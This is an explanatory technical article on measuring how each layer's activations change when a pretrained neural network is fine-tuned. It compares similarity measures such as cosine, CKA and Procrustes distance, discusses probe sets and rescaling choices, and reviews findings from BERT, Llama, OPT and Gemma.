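# Measuring which layers change during fine-tuning by comparing activations before and after

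## Layers, fine-tuning and the two comparisons

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a large, general body of data and trains it further for a narrower job, such as answering questions about a document or telling aircraft apart in photographs. The fine-tuned network normally has the same layers in the same order as the original, but with different numbers inside them. Anyone with both versions can therefore feed them the same inputs, record each layer's activations (the numbers it puts out) and measure how similar the two recordings are. The more a layer's activations have changed, the more the layer has adapted, and much practical work assumes that layers that adapted more also matter more.

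People measure how fine-tuning changes each layer's activations to decide which layers to train, keep or remove in language models and in models that process images or control robots. They often confuse this measurement with another, which compares a layer's input with its output within a single network. The two measurements can give conflicting results for the same layer because of how a layer works.

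### What a layer does

Most of the models in question are transformers, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers for each token, the hidden state, through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, a much-studied model from Meta with seven billion weights, has 32 of them. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the state that came in:

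h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_(l-1) is the hidden state entering layer l, h_l is the hidden state leaving it, and f_l is the layer's own computation. This computation consists of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The output of each part is added to the hidden state separately, as *Deja Vu* (2023) sets out, but the single equation is enough for most purposes. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes the hidden state as a stream that passes along the layers, and each layer takes information from it and adds information to it.

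Applying the equation over and over gives the final hidden state as the starting state plus the sum of every layer's update. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use this sum to explain what happens when someone deletes layer l. One term drops out, and the next layer receives the older state:

h_(l+1) = h_(l-1) + f_(l+1)(h_(l-1))

Layer l+1 can still run if layer l is skipped, because h_(l-1) and h_l are lists of the same length. In a plain chain, where each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it, layer l+1 would then receive a state that lacks layer l's entire transformation, and there would be no reason to expect that state to resemble its normal input.

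A model with a layer removed can run without an error message and still perform badly. Layer l+1 was trained on h_l as its input, and Gromov and colleagues expect the mismatch to do serious damage in general, because it carries through to every later layer. The damage should be small if the missing update was small compared with the state. It should also be worse when the removed layer is early rather than late, since more layers follow.

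*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) tested deletion on networks with the same additive structure as today's language models. The error rose smoothly as more blocks were removed, and was still only around 0.2 with ten of 54 blocks missing. The paper's explanation is that a signal can pass through each block or around it, so the full network has 2^54 routes, and 2^44 remain after the ten deletions.

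In the deeper layers of a transformer, updates tend to be small relative to the hidden state. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes that the state should grow longer with depth because layers only add to it. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) calculated that, at the start of training, the state's length grows roughly with the square root of the depth while each update stays about the same size, so later layers change the state's direction less. An update one tenth as long as the state, and at right angles to it, leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995 between the state before and after, where 1 would mean no change of direction.

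### Pretraining, fine-tuning and freezing

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets them from scratch, which for a language model usually means training it to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Full fine-tuning starts from those weights and allows all of them to change. Subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the task vector, which records how much each weight changed.

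Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, reduces this by leaving each pretrained weight matrix W as it is and learning a small correction, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A, which are long, thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes, with a rank (the short side of B and A) of 8 and a model width of 4,096. A square matrix of that width has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. The before-and-after comparison works the same way with LoRA, because a corrected layer still produces activations that can be compared with those of the pretrained layer.

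Freezing a layer means excluding it from training. The lower layers, those nearest the input, are usually the ones frozen, partly because this saves computation. Training sends an error signal backward from the output, layer by layer, and if the lowest layers are frozen, the signal can stop before it reaches them. *AutoFreeze* (2021) points to the resulting savings in computation and in traffic between machines.

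### Putting a layer back and taking it out

Suppose layer l computes f_l in the pretrained model and g_l in the fine-tuned one. Layer reversion replaces g_l with f_l in the fine-tuned model. Layer deletion removes g_l, so the hidden state passes unchanged to the next layer.

The reverted model is as deep as before, and any drop in performance reflects what the change in that layer contributed. The shortened model takes less compute to run, but its drop in performance reflects everything the layer did, including whatever it learned in pretraining. An early layer that turns raw tokens into usable features might be indispensable even if reverting it doesn't reduce performance.

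*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) applied reversion to vision models, resetting one layer at a time to its weights from before fine-tuning while the others kept their new weights. A large drop in performance showed that the change to that layer was critical.

A reversion that does not reduce accuracy does not prove that the reverted update did nothing. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) paired reversion with retention, which keeps only selected updates and reverts all the others. They fine-tuned the last six visual blocks of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to recognise patterns in synthetic financial charts. Accuracy rose from 13.6% to 98.5%. Reverting the value and output projections, which are part of the attention weights, across those blocks did not reduce accuracy. Yet keeping only the updates to those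 projections recovered 81% of the gain, so other updates could evidently support the same predictions. Liao and colleagues tested components rather than whole layers, but the same caution applies to any reversion.

### Two similarities

The two comparisons start from the same recordings of hidden states and differ in which pair they set side by side:

```
pretrained model:    state in  -->  layer l  -->  state out


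|


|  before-after


|  similarity


|
fine-tuned model:    state in  -->  layer l  -->  state out
                         |                            |
                         +-- input-output similarity -+
```

Before-after similarity compares activations at the same layer in two models, the original and the fine-tuned one. For example, Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, recorded activations at seven depths on a fixed collection of 290 inputs, before and after each fine-tuning run. Such a collection is called a probe set or calibration set. The similarity depends on what the model was fine-tuned for, and it can't be computed without a fine-tuned model.

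Input-output similarity needs only one model, which may never have been fine-tuned. The intuition, as Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, is that removing a layer would have no effect if its output were identical to its input. They also warn that the measure poorly predicts how much removing a layer harms the model, because later layers can amplify a small update into a large one.

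Either similarity can be rescaled across a model's layers and used as a redundancy score, where a higher score means the layer looks more dispensable. The name "redundancy score" alone is therefore not enough to tell which comparison was used. "Change score" is less ambiguous because it refers to one minus the before-after similarity.

The layer equation shows why the two comparisons can give different results. The difference between the two models' hidden states as they leave layer l equals the difference as they entered it plus the difference between the two updates. A layer can therefore show low before-after similarity merely because the layers below it changed. In the extreme case, a layer that adds nothing in either model has an input-output similarity of exactly 1 and could be removed without any loss, yet it has the same before-after similarity as the layer beneath it, however low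 that is.

Something close to this seems to happen in Llama-2-7B. Men and colleagues ranked its layers, numbered from 0 to 31, by input-output similarity on passages from books. They deleted the nine layers that turned the hidden state least, which were layers 21 to 29. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model for sentiment classification, question answering and translation, and compared it with its pretrained version. Before-after similarity was lowest in about the last tenth of the layers. Layer 29 therefore has high input-output similarity and low before-after similarity. The match is approximate, since the two studies used different texts and Men and colleagues measured the model without fine-tuning.

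The opposite combination appears at the bottom of the OPT models, another family from Meta. According to *Deja Vu*, the states entering and leaving an OPT layer point in almost the same direction, except in the first layer, where the update is larger and the similarity low. Billa fine-tuned the smallest OPT model and found that the final layer accounted for all of the measured change, to three decimal places, while the lower layers stayed practically the same. *Deja Vu* studied much larger OPT models than Billa did, but it reports a similar trend across sizes. If the pattern also holds in the smallest model, the first layer transforms its input more than any other layer and hardly changes in fine-tuning.

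### What people want from the ranking

One use of these measurements is choosing which layers to train. Practitioners were freezing lower layers well before anyone had measured closely how much each layer changes. *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019) tested this practice on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. When only the output layer and the task-specific layer were trained, the models reached on average only 64% of their full quality. Training the upper half of the network brought every model close to full fine-tuning, and on one sentiment task the large versions improved with 12 to 16 layers frozen. Training the upper half is therefore often enough, but these results don't show that the lower half would have stayed the same if it had been trained too.

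Measuring how much each layer changes could be a more reliable way to choose which layers to train than trial and error. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) used a distance between representations to find that the significant changes in BERT on Yelp reviews were in the later layers, and then froze the early ones. Training only the last four of twelve layers gave 97.43% accuracy, compared with 97.87% for training all twelve and 93.11% for training only the last. Billa attributes several other practices to the same belief that later layers change more, including placing LoRA corrections late in the network and setting a different learning rate for each depth. All of these practices depend on the pattern being consistent enough to exploit.

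The ranking can also guide model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one by adding their task vectors to the pretrained weights. Merging methods usually discard part of each task vector first to reduce interference between the models, and the ranking can help set how much to discard from each layer. *LEWIS (LayEr WIse Sparsity)* (Chopra, Rambhia and Adve, 2025) measures how far the average size of each layer's activations shifts between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, and keeps more of the update in layers where the shift is larger. This measure is closely related to before-after similarity, but it ignores the direction of the activations.

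To choose layers for deletion, Men and colleagues and Gromov and colleagues both compare hidden states at different depths of one model. This comparison suits deletion because the next layer then receives the deleted layer's input instead of its output. Similarity before and after fine-tuning is a more natural fit for reversion, which replaces the fine-tuned layer with its pretrained version. Deleting a layer because fine-tuning barely changed it also assumes that the new task does not depend on what the layer already did.

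## Computing a redundancy score from activations

A redundancy score based on before-after similarity can be computed in a few lines of code. The usual procedure is to choose a probe set, run the pretrained and fine-tuned models on it, record each layer's output, and calculate one similarity per layer, often after averaging over tokens. Rescaling the similarities across layers gives the redundancy scores, and sorting the scores ranks the layers. Almost every step allows several reasonable choices, which can lead to different rankings for the same two models.

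### Recording and pooling

Both models must receive exactly the same tokens, because otherwise differences between the inputs would count as differences between the models. The number of inputs varies widely between studies. Billa used 290 mathematical and relational items of at most 64 tokens each. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used 100 held-out examples for most tasks, and *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) used 2,048 texts from the web.

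Some researchers build a separate probe set for each kind of input. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) runs vision-language models on mathematics prompts and on other prompts, such as captioning and counting, and gives each layer one score per domain. Those scores use the similarity between a layer's input and output, but the same design would work for comparing activations before and after fine-tuning.

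Activations are usually recorded at the end of each layer, so they include changes carried up from lower layers. Recording only the layer's update to the hidden state would help a little, but the update also depends on the state that enters the layer, which differs between the two models. To isolate a layer's own change, one would have to feed the same hidden state to both versions of the layer.

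Each layer outputs one hidden state per token, and researchers handle these differently. Billa averages over all tokens except padding, the filler that brings inputs to equal length, so BERT-base yields a table of 290 rows and 768 columns at each depth. Wolfram and Schein keep only the last token of each text. Li and colleagues compute token-level similarity without pooling. Chopra compares the two models token by token, then averages the similarities.

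Computing the cosine similarity for each token and then averaging is safer than averaging the activations first, because changes in different tokens can cancel out. Suppose a two-token input has hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 3) before fine-tuning, and (1, 3) and (3, 1) afterwards. The average hidden state is (2, 2) both times, so the averages have a cosine similarity of 1. But each token's hidden states before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the average similarity is also 0.6.

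*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, using 50 images from each of four groups of tasks. The cosine similarity of their mean activations is above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15. Averaging removes much of what varies between recordings and keeps what they have in common, so this result is good evidence that the common part stayed the same, but weaker evidence that the layers still respond the same way to each image.

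### Four ways to compare the recordings

The simplest measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Mean cosine similarity is the cosine similarity between each token's hidden states in the original and fine-tuned models, averaged over all tokens. It is 1 if no hidden state changed direction, and 0 if each one is at right angles to the original.

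Another option is to compare the lengths, or norms, of the activations by subtracting the average of |a| from the average of |b|. The merging method LEWIS uses a score of this kind.

Linear CKA compares whole sets of activations instead of single vectors. Let X be the table of pretrained activations at one layer, with one row per input and one column per dimension, and let Y be the same table for the fine-tuned model. After subtracting each column's mean,

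CKA(X, Y) = ||Y'X||² / (||X'X|| ||Y'Y||)

The prime means swapping rows and columns, and ||·|| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which made CKA popular for comparing neural networks, explains the formula in terms of pairs of inputs. The table XX' contains the dot product of the pretrained model's activations for every pair of inputs, which shows how similarly the model represents them, and YY' does the same for the fine-tuned model. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables when each is written as one long vector.

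Procrustes distance starts from the same centred tables, each divided by its Frobenius norm. It finds the rotation or reflection R that brings Y as close as possible to X, and measures what difference is left:

d(X, Y) = min over R of ||X − YR||

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) gives the solution for the squared distance as 2 − 2||X'Y||\*, where ||·||\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. The squared distance therefore lies between 0 and 2, and the distance itself, which Billa reports, lies between 0 and √2 (about 1.41).

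### What each measure leaves out

Suppose four inputs have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and fine-tuning rotates each by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (0, −1), (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The mean cosine similarity is 0. X'X is diagonal with entries 2 and 8, and Y'Y is diagonal with entries 8 and 2, so both have a Frobenius norm of √68. ||Y'X||² is also 68, so CKA is 68/68 = 1. The Procrustes distance is 0 because rotating the points back makes them match exactly.

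Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that disregards rotation and reflection, because two networks trained from different random starting points can hold the same information in differently ordered neurons, and reordering neurons is a special case of these transformations. They did not want it to disregard every invertible linear transformation, which would include stretching some dimensions more than others. They proved that a measure that does so gives the same result for any two sets of full-rank activations with at least as many dimensions as inputs. Such a measure would have this problem on Billa's probe set, which has 290 inputs and 768 dimensions.

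There is less reason to ignore rotation when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because both started from the same weights and their dimensions already correspond. Rotation also matters for layer reversion. The next layer's weights are fitted to hidden states in particular coordinates, so a rotated state could ruin its computation even with a CKA of 1. Cosine similarity is therefore more relevant for swapping layers between the models, while CKA is better for checking whether a layer still groups the inputs in the same way.

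Doubling every activation doubles the norm but leaves cosine similarity and CKA at 1 and the Procrustes distance at 0. The doubling still matters because the next layer's update would have about half its former influence. In most current language models, each layer rescales its input to a standard size before processing it, so the next layer would compute the same update as before but add it to a state twice as long.

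Adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't change CKA or Procrustes distance, because centring removes the vector. It usually changes cosine similarity, and it can change the model's behaviour.

Cosine similarity is also insensitive to changes in small dimensions when other dimensions are large. If (10, 1) becomes (10, −1), the second number has changed sign, but the cosine similarity is still 99/101, or 0.98. CKA can be even less sensitive. Suppose the first dimension is 10 or −10 depending on the input and the second is 1 or −1, and fine-tuning replaces the second with a 1 or −1 unrelated to its old value. The mean cosine similarity is 0.99 and CKA is 10,000/10,001, so 1 − CKA is only 0.0001. The Procrustes distance is √(2/101), or 0.14.

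| Change to the activations | Mean cosine | Norm | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0 | same | 1 | 0 |
| Doubling | 1 | doubles | 1 | 0 |
| Same vector added to every state | usually falls | usually changes | 1 | 0 |
| Small dimension replaced, large one kept | 0.99 | same | 0.9999 | 0.14 |

CKA responds weakly to small changes in general. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on identifying models derived from one another, proves that 1 − CKA is at most 2ε², where ε is the relative difference between the two centred tables of dot products. A 10% difference can therefore lower CKA by at most 0.02, and a 1% difference by at most 0.0002.

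*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how opening instructions alter a model's activations, derives a similar result and treats it as an advantage because it makes CKA robust to minor disturbances. The study counts a layer as affected when its average CKA falls below 0.95. Under the bound in *AttnDiff*, the table of dot products must change by at least about 16% for CKA to fall that low. This threshold may suit a study of large effects, but it could miss many of the changes that fine-tuning makes in lower layers.

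### Rescaling and ranking

Min-max scaling is a common way to turn similarities into redundancy scores. The layer with the highest similarity gets 1, the layer with the lowest gets 0, and the others fall in between:

r_l = (s_l − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s_l is the similarity at layer l. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* instead uses z-normalisation, which subtracts the average across layers and divides by the standard deviation. The table shows both methods applied to two imaginary models with four layers each.

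| Similarities | Min-max score | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.70 | 1, 0.93, 0.69, 0 | 0.87, 0.70, 0.09, −1.66 |
| 0.999, 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

In the second model, all four layers are practically unchanged, and the differences between them could easily be noise. Yet after rescaling, one layer looks fully redundant and another essential. The second layer scores lower than its counterpart in the first model (0.67 against 0.93), although its raw similarity is higher. Z-normalisation has the same problem.

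A min-max score also depends on the most extreme layer. If the first model had a fifth layer with a similarity of 0.10, the score of the layer at 0.70 would jump from 0 to 0.67, even though that layer had not changed. The order of the layers would stay the same, but a rule that uses the size of the score, such as keeping all layers below 0.5, would no longer keep that layer.

Fine-tuned models often contain one extreme layer. Billa measured CKA and Procrustes distance in OPT-125m, the smallest OPT model, after further training on next-token prediction. The redundancy scores below are those results after min-max scaling, where the layer that changed least scores 1.

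| Relative depth | CKA change | Redundancy from CKA | Procrustes distance | Redundancy from Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.94 |
| 0.40 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.278 | 0 |

At this precision, CKA gives no ranking for the first six depths, while Procrustes distance rises more than tenfold between the first and the sixth. The earlier finding that the final layer accounted for all of the measured change in this model therefore depends on using CKA. A few very large dimensions in OPT's hidden states might explain the difference, as in the example with 10 and 1. The two measures still agreed on whether change grows or shrinks toward the output in all 226 of Billa's main runs.

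A fixed threshold on the raw similarity would avoid the problems of rescaling. *Skip-It?* (2025) defines a layer as geometrically redundant if the expected cosine distance between its input and output is below some small number ε. Under this definition, a model can have no redundant layers, or all of its layers can be redundant. The paper also defines functional redundancy, which depends on whether performance changes. The scores in this section all measure geometric redundancy, even though the word "redundancy" suggests that the layer isn't needed.

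### How many inputs are enough

Ordinary CKA is too high when there are few inputs and many dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for tables of unrelated random numbers. If both tables have N inputs and P dimensions, it reduces to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 290 inputs and 768 dimensions, two unrelated tables would score about 0.73. With 4,096 dimensions, the width of many seven-billion-weight models, they would score 0.93. Procrustes distance has a related problem, because having more dimensions than inputs gives more freedom to rotate one set of points onto the other.

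Real activations usually inflate CKA less than random numbers do, because most of their variation lies along a few directions. For example, when Billa trained Pythia-160m, which has 768 dimensions, to tell sentences apart, CKA on the same 290 inputs fell below 0.1 in most of the middle layers. The inflation can still distort a ranking if activations vary along more directions in some layers than in others.

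Murphy and colleagues recommend using a debiased version of CKA and, as a control, recalculating the similarity after shuffling the rows of one table so that each input is paired with the wrong partner. They tried this while comparing image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brains. For one type of recording, magnetoencephalography, ordinary CKA was just as high after shuffling as before, so the apparent match did not depend on which image a person was looking at. Debiased CKA was about zero both before and after shuffling. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* compares layers within a robot-control model and reports a similarity of 0.02 for a shuffled control, which suggests that its CKA values are not an artefact of this kind.

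A larger probe set also makes the result more stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared six vision models on 500 random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Linear CKA became stable at 10 images per class, or 10,000 images. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy may need fewer inputs, because the two are much more alike than separately trained models, but several of the fine-tuning studies used only 50 to 300.

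Noise, by contrast, can lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical sets of activations reduces CKA to around √(k/P) at most, where P is now the number of inputs and k is the number of dimensions that carry the signal. With four such dimensions and 400 inputs, that limit is around 0.1. A layer could therefore look heavily changed when fine-tuning has only added variation that the rest of the model doesn't use.

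### CKA's known weaknesses

CKA became popular because Kornblith and colleagues showed that it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, which earlier measures could not do. Researchers then used it for many other purposes, including studying what changes when a network learns a new task. Its weaknesses emerged over the next few years.

Ding and colleagues argued in 2021 that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. They removed principal components (the directions along which activations vary) from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and compared the reduced activations with the originals. Their baseline was the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. The CKA difference did not exceed this baseline until 97% of the components were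 gone, when the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the activations had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also be too sensitive. They proved that moving a subset of the points, even a single outlier, far enough in any one direction drives CKA down to a limit that is usually low. They tested this on a small image classifier by shifting the activations of one class in a direction that kept the classes just as easy to separate. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to almost 0, but the same linear classifier still classified both with more than 90% accuracy.

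Davari and colleagues then trained the classifier to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made them all look different. They also arranged the CKA values into pictures, including a Christmas tree, with little loss of accuracy. In one of the altered networks, they found that training had moved a group of points from a single class away from the rest, much as their proof would suggest.

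Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't optimize for a particular CKA value, so these experiments don't show that published comparisons are wrong. Davari and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. But outliers do occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a few dominant inputs accounted for the high CKA between the later layers of large networks.

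Their advice was to use several measures, including simple ones such as Procrustes distance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, supports this advice. It reports that Procrustes distance generally tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA in Ding and colleagues' tests, but that no measure was best in every test.

### The effect of the probe set

Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer Google language model, with the version Google fine-tuned to follow instructions. On ordinary web text, the two models were similar at every depth. On IFEval, a set of prompts that tests how well a model follows instructions, they were much less similar in the later layers. A redundancy score based only on web text would therefore have shown little change in those layers.

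They measured neighbour overlap rather than cosine similarity or CKA. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations in each model, then calculated the share of those neighbours that the two models had in common. With 2,048 texts, the share expected by chance is about 0.5%. Neighbour overlap depends on fine distinctions between similar inputs, and it can disagree with CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that if fine-tuning stretched some distances more than others but kept them all in the same order, every text would keep the same neighbours, while CKA could fall substantially. CKA might therefore not show the same contrast between web text and instructions.

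Wolfram and Schein suggest that later layers may handle the functions that instruction tuning targets, while early layers handle basic grammar that both versions need. They also say that Google may have trained only the later layers. Both explanations fit the result on instruction prompts, and under both, the later layers changed in ways that web text doesn't bring out.

Inputs that are too unnatural cause other problems. When Wolfram and Schein compared different models on random strings of characters, the early and late layers mostly grouped the strings by their last few characters. This made those layers look alike across models for a reason that has little to do with how the models process language.

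Billa's results were less sensitive to the choice of inputs. Replacing the 290 mathematical and relational items with 290 sentences from Wikipedia changed the size of the effects in BERT-base. With masked-word prediction as the training task, for example, the rate at which change grew with depth fell from 0.265 to 0.207. But the order of the layers stayed the same for all five training tasks, probably because neither set was closely tied to what the model learned in fine-tuning. IFEval, in contrast, was designed to test what instruction tuning teaches.

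It is safest to use two probe sets, one from the fine-tuning task and one of general text. A layer whose activations change only on the task set has adapted specifically to the task. If they change on both sets, the layer has changed more broadly, and reverting it could affect abilities unrelated to the task.

### Comparing features instead of raw activations

Even with suitable inputs, activations can change in ways that matter while their cosine similarity stays high. Chopra looked for such changes using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Its encoder converts the vector into a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the original vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with as few active features as possible. Ideally,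 each feature stands for something people can recognise, such as computer code or a polite refusal.

Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, a 26-layer model from Google, separately on four tasks and recorded activations at three layers. Google had already tuned this model to follow instructions, so the comparison covers only the additional fine-tuning. Google had also published sparse autoencoders for the model, the largest of which turn its 1,152 dimensions into 262,144 features. Chopra applied these autoencoders, unchanged, to the activations from before and after fine-tuning. Each cell below gives the cosine similarity of the raw activations, followed by that of the features.

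| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning leaves the raw activations largely unchanged but alters much of what they represent. However, part of this contrast comes from the scale of cosine similarity, where a value close to 1 can still reflect a considerable change. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either vector.

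The autoencoder probably exaggerates the change as well. Each feature has a threshold, and any value below it becomes zero. Suppose two features have a threshold of 1 and both start at 1.05, and fine-tuning lowers one to 0.95. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned values is 0.999 without the threshold, but 0.71 with it, because the lowered feature becomes zero. Small shifts like this across thousands of features could greatly reduce the similarity without much change in meaning.

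The autoencoder may also describe the fine-tuned model's activations poorly, because it learned its dictionary from the original model's activations. Chopra doesn't report how accurately it reconstructs the new ones. If its accuracy fell sharply, the lower feature similarity would partly reflect this poor fit. A useful check would be to add random changes to the original activations, equal in size to those from fine-tuning, and measure how far the feature similarity falls. Only a drop beyond that would be specific to fine-tuning.

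Raw cosine similarity, on the other hand, may understate the change. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector before it computes features, which can remove a large component that all activations share. In the earlier example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting (10, 0) from both leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The true change in Gemma probably lies between the two sets of numbers, but we can't narrow that range further from these results.

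The gap between the raw and feature similarities matters less once they are scaled into a redundancy score. On the sentence task, min-max scaling turns the raw similarities into 1, 0.89 and 0, and the feature similarities into 1, 0.86 and 0. Layer 22 changed the most on every task by either measure. The order of layers 7 and 13 is less certain, because on mathematics and tool calling, layer 7 changed less than layer 13 by the raw activations but more by the features.

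### What to report with a score

Anyone who publishes a redundancy score should first say which similarity it uses, before-after or input-output, and which two models or two points in one model it compares. "Pretrained" is too vague if the starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, as Chopra's had. Readers also need to know:

- where the probe inputs came from, how many there were, and whether they resemble the fine-tuning data
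- where in each layer the recording took place, and whether the averaging over tokens came before or after the similarity
- the exact measure, including any centring and, for CKA, whether it was the debiased version
- the raw similarity of every layer, next to the rescaled score

Two baselines help interpret the raw values. Shuffling the rows gives the similarity level for unrelated activations, and repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed shows how much each layer's similarity varies between runs. If two layers differ by less than this variation, their order in the ranking means little. Repeating the comparison with a second measure and a second probe set shows whether the ranking depends on the method. Both checks take very little extra work once the two models are loaded.

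## Which layers change most in language models, and why

In nearly every language model that researchers have compared with its fine-tuned version, hidden states changed more near the output than near the input. The cause is harder to establish, because later layers often receive larger weight updates but also pass on changes from earlier layers. A later layer's activations can therefore change a lot even when its own weights changed little.

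### From BERT to larger models

The pattern first became familiar from BERT, a Google model usually fine-tuned for one task at a time. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned its 12-layer version on three tasks. For a sample of 5,000 tokens, they calculated the cosine similarities between pairs of tokens within each model, then correlated the pretrained model's values with the fine-tuned model's. The correlation is a measure of before-after similarity much like CKA.

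The layers nearest the input hardly changed on any task, but the depth at which larger changes began varied. After training on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), even the second-to-last layer had a similarity score of 0.84. After training on question answering, similarity fell steeply above layer 7. Training on dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between words, changed the network from layers 4 and 5 upward. This was unexpected because earlier work suggested that pretrained BERT already contained much of the grammatical information the task needs.

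Even BERT's higher layers kept part of their original structure after fine-tuning. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports a correlation above 0.5 between their original and fine-tuned representations.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, used CKA to compare three BERT-type models on twelve tasks. They looked only at the special token whose final hidden state these models use for classification. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers stayed close to their pretrained versions, while the later layers became largely unlike any layer of the pretrained model.

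The later layers did resemble one another. In ALBERT, trained on a small inference task, roughly the first 10 and the last 14 layers formed two separate blocks. Layers in the second block therefore had low before-after similarity even though their activations changed little from one layer to the next, a combination also found in layer 29 of Llama-2-7B. The third model, ELECTRA, mostly lacked these blocks. Phang and colleagues suspect this is because it was pretrained on a different task, spotting replaced words.

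More recent studies mostly agree that the later layers change most. In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, app reviews and news headlines. Cosine similarity was close to 1 in the early layers and dropped noticeably beyond layer 10, most for the headlines. Nadipalli averaged the activations before comparing them, so the early layers may have changed more than these values suggest.

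*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned releases of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the output. The distance between the two versions' average hidden states was below 1 for most of the network and above 12 at the end. Part of that increase may be due to activations being much larger in the last layers.

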